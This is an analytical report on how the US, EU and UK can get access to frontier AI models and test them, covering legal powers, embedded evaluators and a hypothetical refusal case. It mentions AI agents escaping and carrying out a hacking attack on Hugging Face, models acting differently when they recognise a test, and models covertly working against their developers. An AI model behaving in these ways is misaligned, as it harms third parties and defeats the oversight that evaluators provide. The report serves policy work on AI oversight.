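The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. The phrase "such a determination" is slightly ambiguous, since it could refer to the threshold, the designation of a particular model, or both. CAISI is not on that list, although the Commerce Secretary had made it industry's main point of contact for testing. NIST is only on the longer list of bodies to consult about the section as a whole.

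A developer that wants to take part then asks the government whether a model it is building meets the designation. Answering presumably requires running the benchmark, but the order sets no time limit for this and does not specify what access the testers need. If the model meets the designation, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners, with protections for secrecy and intellectual property. The developer and the government also choose together which trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, get the model early.

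The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, though people often describe them as a period before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to selected banks on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government's access could begin no earlier than 1 September, and the government could keep testing during October only if the developer agreed. The order says "up to" 30 days, so three days would satisfy it. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reported that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days.

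The order does not require a developer to wait for the result or act on it. The section ends by stating that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models, but this does not stop officials from using other laws, such as export controls.

The agencies met their deadline. On Monday 3 August, a White House official said the administration had finalised the tests (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The official did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report results. The next day, officials went through the framework with a group of companies. An article carried by the AI Now Institute named Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among those that would be allowed to know the details.

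### Secret rules, and a lawsuit to publish them

Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmark and the threshold are classified, while the framework, which contains the rules for taking part, is unclassified but unpublished.

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that builds tests with CAISI, said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models overfit to widely distributed tests, meaning that they learn the test itself and score above their real ability. A published threshold would also let a developer aim just below it, and hacking tasks written by the NSA could reveal a good deal about the agency's methods to foreign governments. These reasons apply only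 weakly to the terms of participation. Asked about the unclassified part, a White House spokesperson said that unclassified material will not necessarily be released to everyone, according to TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale*.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked four agencies for the records on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act. Ten days later the office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources for the search, according to a court filing by Protect Democracy (2026). The group sued on 1 September. The defendants are the cyber director's office, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments, according to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The group did not sue the NSA, which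 makes the determination. It asked the court to order the release of all unclassified material by 30 September, including the names of the participating companies and the criteria for granting or denying access to models. Congress had to decide by that date whether to renew legal protections that the government says it needs for GOLD EAGLE, its programme for collecting reports of software flaws, and Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) gives this as the reason for the deadline.

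The group mainly fears favouritism. It argues that the executive branch now chooses which companies may release products and which customers get them, and that this administration has punished AI companies before. The first claim somewhat overstates the order, which gives the government no power to block a release. But a company that depends on federal contracts may not feel free to refuse, and TechTarget noted that nobody knew whether the scheme would be voluntary in practice for such vendors. OpenAI had already agreed to restrict GPT-5.6 at the administration's request.

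Secrecy causes a more basic problem for verification, because if a model is later used in an attack, outsiders cannot tell whether its review missed the danger, used outdated tests or never took place. In September, Semafor reported on a letter from more than two dozen organisations on the left and the right asking for publication.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the order, as she reads it, lets the NSA's director both set the standard and decide whether a model meets it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. She proposes bringing in federally funded research centres as assessors. On 9 October, more than two months after the framework was finished, she noted that there were still no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The NSA has the expertise to judge hacking ability, but it reportedly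 pushed for export controls before Fable came out, which makes it a less comfortable choice as the only judge.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. On 29 September both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for independent auditors or evaluators.

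Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, makes the case for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that outsiders have usually seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release, when the company may already have been using the model internally for months. Many risks also depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo points out that testing a final version could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the behaviour arose earlier in development. Apollo hopes to do this kind of work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

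Anthropic has largely kept its promise with one evaluator. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's access had begun. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Their access excludes customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR may publicly challenge these redactions without revealing what they cover.

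SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs approval before it publishes. Accenture was the first evaluator Anthropic named, but the two companies already ran a joint business group, and Anthropic pays for the evaluation work. In an open letter cited in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued that nobody with other significant business with a developer should evaluate it.

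OpenAI has moved more slowly and given less. Its pilot with METR and Redwood ran from 21 July to 11 August, before the pledges. OpenAI staff accompanied the two researchers on site, and the researchers' OpenAI-issued devices never left the building. The researchers wrote a 61-page report for the company but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

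In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whatever the reason for the dismissals, a right to interview staff is of little use if the staff think they could lose their jobs for talking.

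On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the evaluation, they may receive material including source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Six Apollo researchers will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but agreed not to withhold it merely because it looks bad.

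This access is more limited than an employee's. Apollo may talk only to staff whom OpenAI has approved, although it can suggest names. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that standards for such evaluations do not exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of partners but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. That conclusion seems right on the published terms.

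A government can use these teams' reports, but the teams do not work for it. The developer picks them, and the terms made public so far mostly cover what they may publish and when. An agreement that lets an embedded team brief the government directly would better serve an official who needs an answer within days.

### When a developer declines, delays or sends a different model

A developer can decline to take part in the American scheme without breaking any rule. Officials can then use compulsory powers, where they have them, or wait for the release and test the model through the public interface, when everyone else has it too. A refusal is poor evidence of danger, because the company may just be protecting its secrets. But a developer that makes an extraordinary claim and then refuses a test should not expect a government to act on the claim.

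Delay is harder to spot because the developer has technically agreed to give access. METR had relatively little time to test o3 in 2025, and said that more effort to draw out the model's abilities would probably have produced higher scores. A low score from a rushed test is therefore weak evidence of low ability. The remedy is to agree in advance on a minimum number of working days, counted from when the testers have a working model, and to publish that number with the result. An agency that gets fewer days can then report that the test was inconclusive.

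A developer may also supply a different version from the one it releases, often simply because training continues until shortly before launch. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors of o3 had received early checkpoints as well as the final candidates for release. Results from an early checkpoint may understate what the finished model can do. Safeguards can also change during an assessment. METR and Redwood noted that OpenAI was expanding its monitoring system while they were reviewing it.

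The easiest check is to repeat part of the test on the released product through an ordinary account, preferably with harmless programming problems, which safeguards should not block. If the public version does much better than the version the testers received, the earlier result no longer applies to the released product, and the developer has to explain the difference. Similar scores are reassuring but do not prove that the two models are the same. To prove that, someone independent would have to compare the tested weights with those running on the developer's servers. An evaluator inside the company could do this, but a government with only API access could not.

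## Legal powers to demand evidence, and their limits

If a developer refuses access, a government needs legal power to compel it. By early December 2026, the European Union had a law that lets officials demand the model itself. American agencies can compel documents and testimony under older laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, and the Commerce Department can restrict who may use a model. Britain's AISI cannot compel developers to do anything. So far, governments have used their powers over AI developers mainly to ask questions and, with the Fable 5 order, to take products offline. No government is known to have forced a developer to hand over a model for testing.

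### What the EU can demand

The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission, which acts through its AI Office, could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Companies that provide models with "systemic risk" have the strictest duties. These are the most capable models, whose failures could harm people across the EU.

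The European Commission has recruited 60 outside experts to a panel that can prompt an investigation by issuing a formal alert. An alert needs the support of a simple majority, according to SpringLex's copy of the panel's rules, *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). It must give facts and reasons for suspecting that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission may then use its investigative powers but does not have to, under the text on its *Article 90* page.

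The Commission normally begins an investigation by requesting information. It can require a developer to hand over the technical and safety documentation that the Act obliges developers to keep, and anything else needed to judge compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page. A developer's lawyers may answer for it, but the developer remains responsible if the answers are wrong. The article covers only the company that provides the model, so the Commission cannot use it to question a customer, a rival or an outside evaluator who holds the test logs.

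The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the developer's answers were not enough to show whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk, "in particular" after an alert from the panel. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the alert as one of the triggers, but the words "in particular" suggest that the office can investigate a systemic risk without one. The office must consult a board of member states' representatives before evaluating a model, and it can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

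Article 92 is vague about what access the developer must give. It mentions APIs, source code and other "appropriate technical means". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, is much more specific. Officials may ask for the weights, the source code, the hosting infrastructure, and every level of access the developer's own employees have. They may set a minimum connection speed and make the developer switch off any logging that would show what they tested. The developer must also remove technical constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". The regulation entitles officials to more access than METR has at Anthropic, where the models' architecture is off limits.

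If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can request measures to reduce it. It can also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and make a developer's own promises binding, according to the European Commission's *Article 93*. In urgent cases, the July regulation allows it to keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin. It can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act, meaning the evidence supports the finding unless the developer can rebut it.

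The European Commission's *Article 101* backs these powers with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access to a model and giving a misleading answer are separate grounds for a fine. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, plus annexes. The Court of Justice of the EU can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Under the EU's general rules, a company can also challenge a binding decision in court within two months, but it must obey in the meantime unless the court suspends the decision.

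### What Brussels has done so far

OpenAI and Anthropic both briefed the Commission on their hacking incidents before the powers took effect. On 31 July, an official said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally", according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. This fits the Commission's general approach, which it sets out in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, of trying informal compliance talks first and keeping its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough.

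The first binding requests went out in late August. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received them, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to the 29th. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported the Commission's confirmation on 1 September. The safety inquiry was probably smaller than the figure of 30 suggests. According to Mondaq, the more than 30 companies were those that had not published summaries of their training data, and separate requests asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. In October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients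 and said that several Chinese firms had also received requests, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

The Commission later asked about the incidents themselves. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that the questions were sent on 6 November, but Bloomberg dates them to October, so there may have been two rounds. Virkkunen said the companies had filed the incident reports that the Act requires, but that her officials lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. If so, demanding documents has a weakness, because a developer cannot hand over a record of something it never noticed.

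Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. More than three months after the first requests, the Commission had not publicly begun testing a model.

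Limited capacity may be part of the reason. Before the powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. In September the Commission was still building secure facilities to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Without such facilities, the right to demand a model's weights is of limited use, because the office would have nowhere safe to store them.

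Whether the Act covers the models involved is also disputed. Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reported OpenAI's statement that an internal research model not intended for release had driven most of the Hugging Face activity. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who said the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. Some experts reject this legal argument, and the courts have not settled it. The duty to notify the Commission of an advanced model while it is still in development gives the argument some support. But even if the argument is right, it applies only after a model has escaped, so it would not help an official check an alarming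 announcement about a model still in the laboratory.

### American powers over papers, people and exports

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American consumer protection law. When it suspects an unfair or deceptive practice, it can send a company a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena. Under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, it can also order companies to file reports for a study, even when it suspects no wrongdoing. *FTC opens investigation into Big Tech's partnerships with leading AI startups* (O'Brien, 2024) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic received such orders about their investors in January 2024.

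In its 2026 safety probe, the FTC sent civil investigative demands to Anthropic and OpenAI in mid-October. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, citing Axios, reported that the demands sought documents on incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, and that third parties would receive subpoenas later. Being able to subpoena third parties is an advantage over the Commission's power to question only developers. Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*, also citing Axios, said the demands ran to 50 pages and that the FTC had since required testimony from Anthropic executives.

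These powers take time to use. In October, the FTC sent nine companies Section 6(b) orders for a study of pricing and gave them 45 days to answer, according to National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study*. A recipient must respond or petition the agency to narrow or cancel the order, according to National Law Review's *FTC to Launch New Study on Personalized Pricing*. A company that receives a civil investigative demand has at most 20 days to file such a petition. If the agency rejects the petition and the company still refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand, which can take months.

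The FTC is better placed to check claims about a model's safeguards than claims about its dangers. A company needs a reasonable basis for any factual claim in its advertising. In 2025, for example, the agency acted against Workado, which advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate when testing found it was 53% accurate on general-purpose writing. This law fits a claim that a model's safeguards stop hackers, because customers may rely on it, but is harder to apply to a claim that a model could attack a bank, unless the company is exaggerating the danger to sell something. The FTC can use a civil investigative demand to seek documents, "tangible things", written answers and testimony, but it is unsettled whether it could demand a working login to a model with its safeguards off.

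Congress can subpoena documents and witnesses for any inquiry connected to possible legislation. But its inquiries usually start with a letter, which a company can answer late or not at all. On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, asked OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack and requested documents by 1 October. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* reported his complaint that outside reviewers could not query the internal model involved in 95% of the attack activity. House members had earlier asked OpenAI for incident logs by 24 August, and the company provided some of them a week late, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026).

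A subpoena would make such a request legally binding, but enforcing it is also slow. The full House or Senate can refer a refusal to the Justice Department as criminal contempt, and the department decides whether to prosecute. The Senate can also ask a court to order compliance. Neither chamber has a testing laboratory, so even if a committee obtained a model, it would need an agency or an outside evaluator to run it.

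Export-control law works much faster, as Anthropic's case showed in June. The Commerce Department can tell a company by letter that it needs a licence, and the requirement applies immediately. The law also lets the department inspect records and issue subpoenas to enforce the controls. In practice, the department gets evidence mainly because developers that want a licence have to satisfy the officials who grant it. Congress exempted these decisions from most of the rules companies ordinarily use to challenge agencies in court, though companies can still bring constitutional claims. The Fable controls ended without resolving whether letting a foreigner use a model on an American server counts as an export at all.

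The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the closest thing the US government has to a general power to collect test results. Section 705 lets the government demand reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony in order to administer the Act, and wilful refusal is a crime. In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the Act to require developers of the largest models to report on their training, their security and the results of their red-teaming. In January 2024 the White House said it was compelling such reports. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and a Commerce Department rule that would have required regular reports never took effect.

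Even under Biden, the government asked developers for the results of their own tests, not for the models. Other parts of the Act let the President put government contracts ahead of a company's other work, and a future administration might argue that this power lets it order a version of a model without safeguards. That would be a new use of a law Congress wrote for steel and munitions. Section 705 lapses unless Congress keeps renewing it, so officials would have to check that it was in force before relying on it.

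### Britain relies on consent

No Act of Parliament gives AISI powers over developers. The institute tested Mythos and Fable because Anthropic let it. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's programme, repeated the idea in softer terms, but the promise has not become law.

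Other British regulators have compulsory powers, but for narrower purposes. To enforce the Online Safety Act, the communications regulator Ofcom can make an online service run a test while Ofcom staff watch remotely. The Information Commissioner can demand documents and inspect how a company handles personal data. Neither regulator's powers were designed for finding out whether a model can break into a network, and a developer could reasonably object if a regulator used them as a pretext to investigate that.

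The table sets out these powers as they stood in early December 2026.

| Power and holder | Trigger | What it reaches | Speed | How a developer can contest it | Use on AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU information request (Commission) | A need to assess compliance with the AI Act | The developer's documents and answers | Deadline set in each request | Ask for more time; defend itself before any fine; go to court | Since August 2026 |
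| EU model evaluation (AI Office) | Insufficient answers, or a systemic risk to investigate | The model, weights, source code and hosting systems | Deadline set in each decision | Object to the chosen experts; go to court | None publicly known |
| EU corrective measures (Commission) | Necessity; for risk-reduction measures, an evaluation that raised serious concern | Changes to a model, restriction, withdrawal or recall | Interim measures possible in urgent cases | Offer commitments; go to court | None publicly known |
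| FTC demands and orders | A suspected unfair or deceptive practice, or a study | Documents, reports and testimony, including from third parties | Weeks, or months if a company resists | Petition the FTC; resist enforcement in court | 2024 and 2026 |
| Congressional subpoena | An inquiry with a legislative purpose | Documents and testimony | Days on paper, often months | Refuse, then defend a contempt case or lawsuit | Letters to OpenAI about Hugging Face in 2026 |
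| Export licensing (Commerce) | National security or foreign policy | Who may receive or use a model; related records | Same day | Few routes, mainly constitutional claims | June 2026 |
| Defense Production Act, Section 705 (President) | Information needed to administer the Act | Reports, records and testimony | Deadline set by the government | Go to court | Reports under Biden's order, since revoked |
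| AISI | None | Whatever a developer agrees to share | Depends on the developer | Decline | Voluntary testing only |

### Secrecy limits publication more than collection

In most cases developers cannot withhold their weights, code and test methods on the ground that they are trade secrets, though they often raise this objection. The US Supreme Court wrote in *Federal Open Market Committee v. Merrill* (1979) that there is no absolute privilege for trade secrets, and the European Commission assumes throughout its July regulation that officials will receive them.

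Confidentiality rules restrict what officials may disclose after they obtain evidence. An American federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it reveals secrets that a company submitted under a promise of confidentiality. Members of Congress face looser rules, since the Constitution protects them from lawsuits over what they say in official proceedings. A developer therefore has more reason to fear a leak from a congressional committee than from the FTC.

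In Europe, a developer must identify and justify each secret it claims, or the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. If officials want to disclose something the developer has claimed as secret, they must warn it and give it a week to object. If the file on an accused company contains another company's secrets, the accused company's outside lawyers and experts can read them, but its employees cannot. A regulator can therefore know that a claim is false but be unable to publish the best evidence, so the next government to hear the claim may have to investigate it from scratch.

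### Searches, speech and retaliation

The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches, but it rarely blocks a demand for company documents. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), a case about the FTC, the Supreme Court held that such demands are lawful if the agency has authority over the subject, the demand is not too vague and the material is reasonably relevant. A company also cannot withhold records on the grounds that they might incriminate it.

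Entering a laboratory is harder. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses them entry, except in a few closely regulated trades such as firearms dealing and mining. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court read that list narrowly and held that hotel owners must have a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker when police demand their guest records. A law that let inspectors enter AI companies without notice would probably face the same challenge. Congress could try to make AI development a closely regulated industry, but it is unclear whether the courts would accept that.

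The First Amendment's protection of free speech also limits what the government can force a company to say. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined hate speech and extremism. A developer could cite that case against a duty to publish its opinion of how dangerous its model is. It would have a much weaker argument against giving an agency its existing test logs in confidence, because the logs are factual records.

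The nearest precedent for demanding a model with its safeguards off is a 2016 case in which a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would disable security features on a dead gunman's iPhone, so that the FBI could guess the passcode. Apple argued that code is speech and that the government could not force its engineers to write any. The FBI got into the phone another way and dropped the case, so higher courts never decided the question. By analogy, a government would have a stronger legal case for demanding a safeguards-off version that already exists than for ordering a developer to train one. Developers often have such versions because their own researchers need them.

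A company can also claim that an investigation punishes it for its opinions. Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog, won a ruling that blocked an FTC demand before the agency had tried to enforce it. The group says a recent Supreme Court decision supports its victory, according to Dreid (2026), *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win*. A judge hearing a similar complaint from the American Academy of Pediatrics was more doubtful, and wondered whether a ruling of retaliation would set a bad precedent for future commissions, according to Foretek (2026), *FTC's Gender Care Policy Might Not Sink Probe, Judge Says*. Anthropic has fought the Trump administration openly, so it could plausibly make the same complaint about a demand it disliked. Officials who expect that complaint should write down their technical reasons for a demand before they send it.

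### Companies and secrets in other countries

The AI Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, and developers outside the EU generally have to appoint a representative inside it. American courts can order a company within their jurisdiction to produce records that it controls, even if the servers are abroad. It is harder to collect evidence from a company with no local office, staff or assets. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval, so a Chinese developer might break one country's law by obeying another's. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so officials can often test a model without the developer's help, but they would still need that help to learn how the company trained the model or what its staff knew.

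Governments can also shut out each other's testers. The June order covered every foreign national, which on its face included British and European officials. Virkkunen responded that Europe was not a security risk (The Star, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*, 2026). A similar order might stop a European evaluation of an American model, even if the AI Act allowed it. Bloomberg noted that formal EU cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could worsen relations with President Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American firms.

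Regulators cannot use fines to force developers to disclose classified information. If an American developer's model has been tested on the US government's classified hacking benchmark, the developer cannot share the result with EU regulators without the government's permission, because unauthorised disclosure is a crime. Under *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the government can also withhold evidence in American courts if its release would endanger national security. A developer that challenged an order based on NSA tests might therefore have to argue against evidence it had never seen.

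### When the test itself could be a crime

The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 both make it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. Testing a model on a cyber range raises little legal difficulty, because the owner of the range has agreed to the attack. But an order that compels a developer to provide a model does not authorise anyone to enter a third party's network, which could happen if the model escapes the range. Testers therefore need strong isolation and written limits on what the model may attack. Both statutes generally require intent or knowledge, and courts have little experience of deciding whose intent counts when a model picks the target itself.

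The American law exempts authorised work by law-enforcement and intelligence agencies. This exemption covers the NSA, but it doesn't obviously cover CAISI, which is part of a standards agency.

Testers who jailbreak a commercial product through an ordinary account usually break its terms of use. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people allowed to use a computer do not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act merely by using the computer for a forbidden purpose, but it left open whether limits written only in a contract can count. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. A later administration could withdraw that policy, and the policy does not stop a developer from suing or closing the account. Britain's Computer Misuse Act has no defence for security research, though ministers have discussed adding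 one. A government can remove much of the risk by getting the developer's written permission, but asking for it would warn a developer whose claim the government may want to check without notice.

### A refusal, worked through

Suppose a company sells Model Y in Europe and tells the AI Office that the model could not complete an attack on a company network, even with its safeguards off. University researchers have published results that suggest otherwise. The office asks for a version without safeguards, and the company refuses, saying that version is an internal research tool and too dangerous to share. The company and dates in this example are invented, but the rules are real.

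On day 1 the office sends a binding information request with a ten-day deadline. The office asks for the complete logs, whether a version of the model without refusal training exists, which employees use it, and what harness, budget and number of attempts the company used in the tests supporting its claim. The answers might settle the matter. If the company's staff made three attempts with 5 million tokens each, the tests are very little evidence for the claim, because AISI found in April that models were still improving at 100 million tokens.

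Suppose the answers confirm that the version exists but the logs contain little detail. Around day 15, after consulting the board, the office adopts a decision demanding access. The decision should specify the exact version, require the company to turn off its filters, and set a minimum speed. Ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each could use up to 1 billion tokens, which would require about 2,300 tokens per second to finish in five days. Without a minimum speed in the decision, the company could comply with a connection so slow that the test would take months.

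The company now has a respectable legal argument that the Commission's power over "the general-purpose AI model concerned" covers only the product on sale, not a research version that no customer has used. The office replies that refusal training is a technical constraint that impedes the evaluation, and that the company's employees already have the access the office wants. The office's argument seems stronger, but the July regulation does not mention models with their safeguards off, and a court could disagree.

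The office can avoid the dispute by demanding the weights of the product on sale. Weights are explicitly listed in the regulation, and testers who hold them can run the model without the company's filters and fine-tune it to stop refusing requests. This approach is legally safer, but holding the weights creates a risk of theft. The testing also takes time and skilled staff, and poor fine-tuning could damage the model's abilities, which would make the company's claim look true.

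If the company refuses this as well, the office can send preliminary findings on, say, day 30. The company has at least 21 days to reply, so the office could fine it on about day 51 at the earliest, and real cases would take far longer. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments in passing but sets no daily rate, so it is unclear whether the total penalty would keep rising while the company refused. A company that expects to earn billions from the model might decide to pay rather than comply.

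Officials could also try to take Model Y off the market. Their power to request risk-reducing measures depends on an evaluation, which the company has blocked, but the clause on withdrawal and recall has no such condition. A court would probably still ask whether withdrawal was proportionate when nobody had tested the model. An interim ban needs evidence of urgent and serious danger, and a refusal alone is weak evidence of that. The office would do better to combine the refusal with the university's results and its own tests of the public version. According to Mondaq, the office can also inspect premises and interview people when a developer builds products on its own model, so it might be able to question the engineers who ran the three attempts.

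If Model Y were not yet on sale, the case would probably end at the first step, because the European Commission says it will not apply the rules during testing. In Washington, CAISI could not compel the company to cooperate. The FTC could demand the logs behind the company's statement if the statement had reached customers, and the Commerce Department could threaten a licence requirement that might last until the company cooperated. In London, AISI could test the public version and publish the result, noting that the company had refused to provide anything more.

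## Choosing who tests, and what it costs

Access to a model is of little use without people who know how to test it. A government can use its own staff or an intelligence agency, or bring in a research centre, a university, a nonprofit or a security firm. No single one of these is skilled, independent, cleared to handle secrets, fast and cheap, so officials do best to combine them. AISI did this for Zero Energy, a simulated company network on which it published results in December 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI built the network with SpecterOps, an American security company. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, helped review the network's security design.

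### Six kinds of tester

The table gives rough judgements, and individual organisations vary a good deal.

| Tester | Skill | Independence | Clearance | Speed | Price to the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government staff (AISI, CAISI) | High where the agency has kept a team together | Takes no fees, but needs developers' consent | Some staff | Days, if the tools exist | Salaries and tools |
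| Intelligence agencies (NSA, GCHQ) | Highest on real attacks | Free of developers, but may want the model for themselves | Full | Days, if it is a priority | Inside secret budgets |
| Federally funded research centres | High on security, less certain on the newest AI | Free of developers, but dependent on a sponsoring agency | Full at many sites | Weeks, under an existing contract | High |
| Universities | Deep but uneven | Usually good, though some laboratories take company grants | Rare | Months | Low |
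| Nonprofit evaluators | High on AI agents | Depends on donors, and on developers for access | Rare | Days to weeks | Low |
| Security firms paid by developers | High on hacking | Weakest | Some staff | Days to weeks | Nothing, which is the problem |

Governments need their own staff even when outsiders do most of the testing, because someone has to write the contract, notice a weak test and explain the result to a minister. Staff can also write test tasks before a model arrives. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute moved early to automated tests partly because it often had only a short time with a model before its release. A tester who starts writing tasks only when the model arrives would probably spend most of that time on them.

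Intelligence agencies know the most about how real attackers work, and they can compare a test result with secret information about who is trying to misuse the model. But they have their own uses for a model that finds software flaws, as the NSA did for Mythos. They also seldom publish their evidence, which is why outsiders could not interpret the NSA's conclusion about Fable 5.

Private firms often have specialists whom a civilian agency would struggle to hire. Irregular, a security company that tests models for developers, uses real software and hardware for its hardest exercises. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 39% of the challenges graded hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that neither model solved any in the top grade. A government could make good use of that comparison if it knew who paid for the work and who could edit the report.

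### Conflicts of interest

A developer that pays a tester can influence the result without asking for anything, since the tester knows who will award the next contract. The influence is most likely to affect small decisions that the tester could defend individually, such as stopping after five attempts, using an ordinary test harness or putting the worst finding late in the report. It could bias the results in either direction, since developers sometimes gain by exaggerating a danger and sometimes by playing it down.

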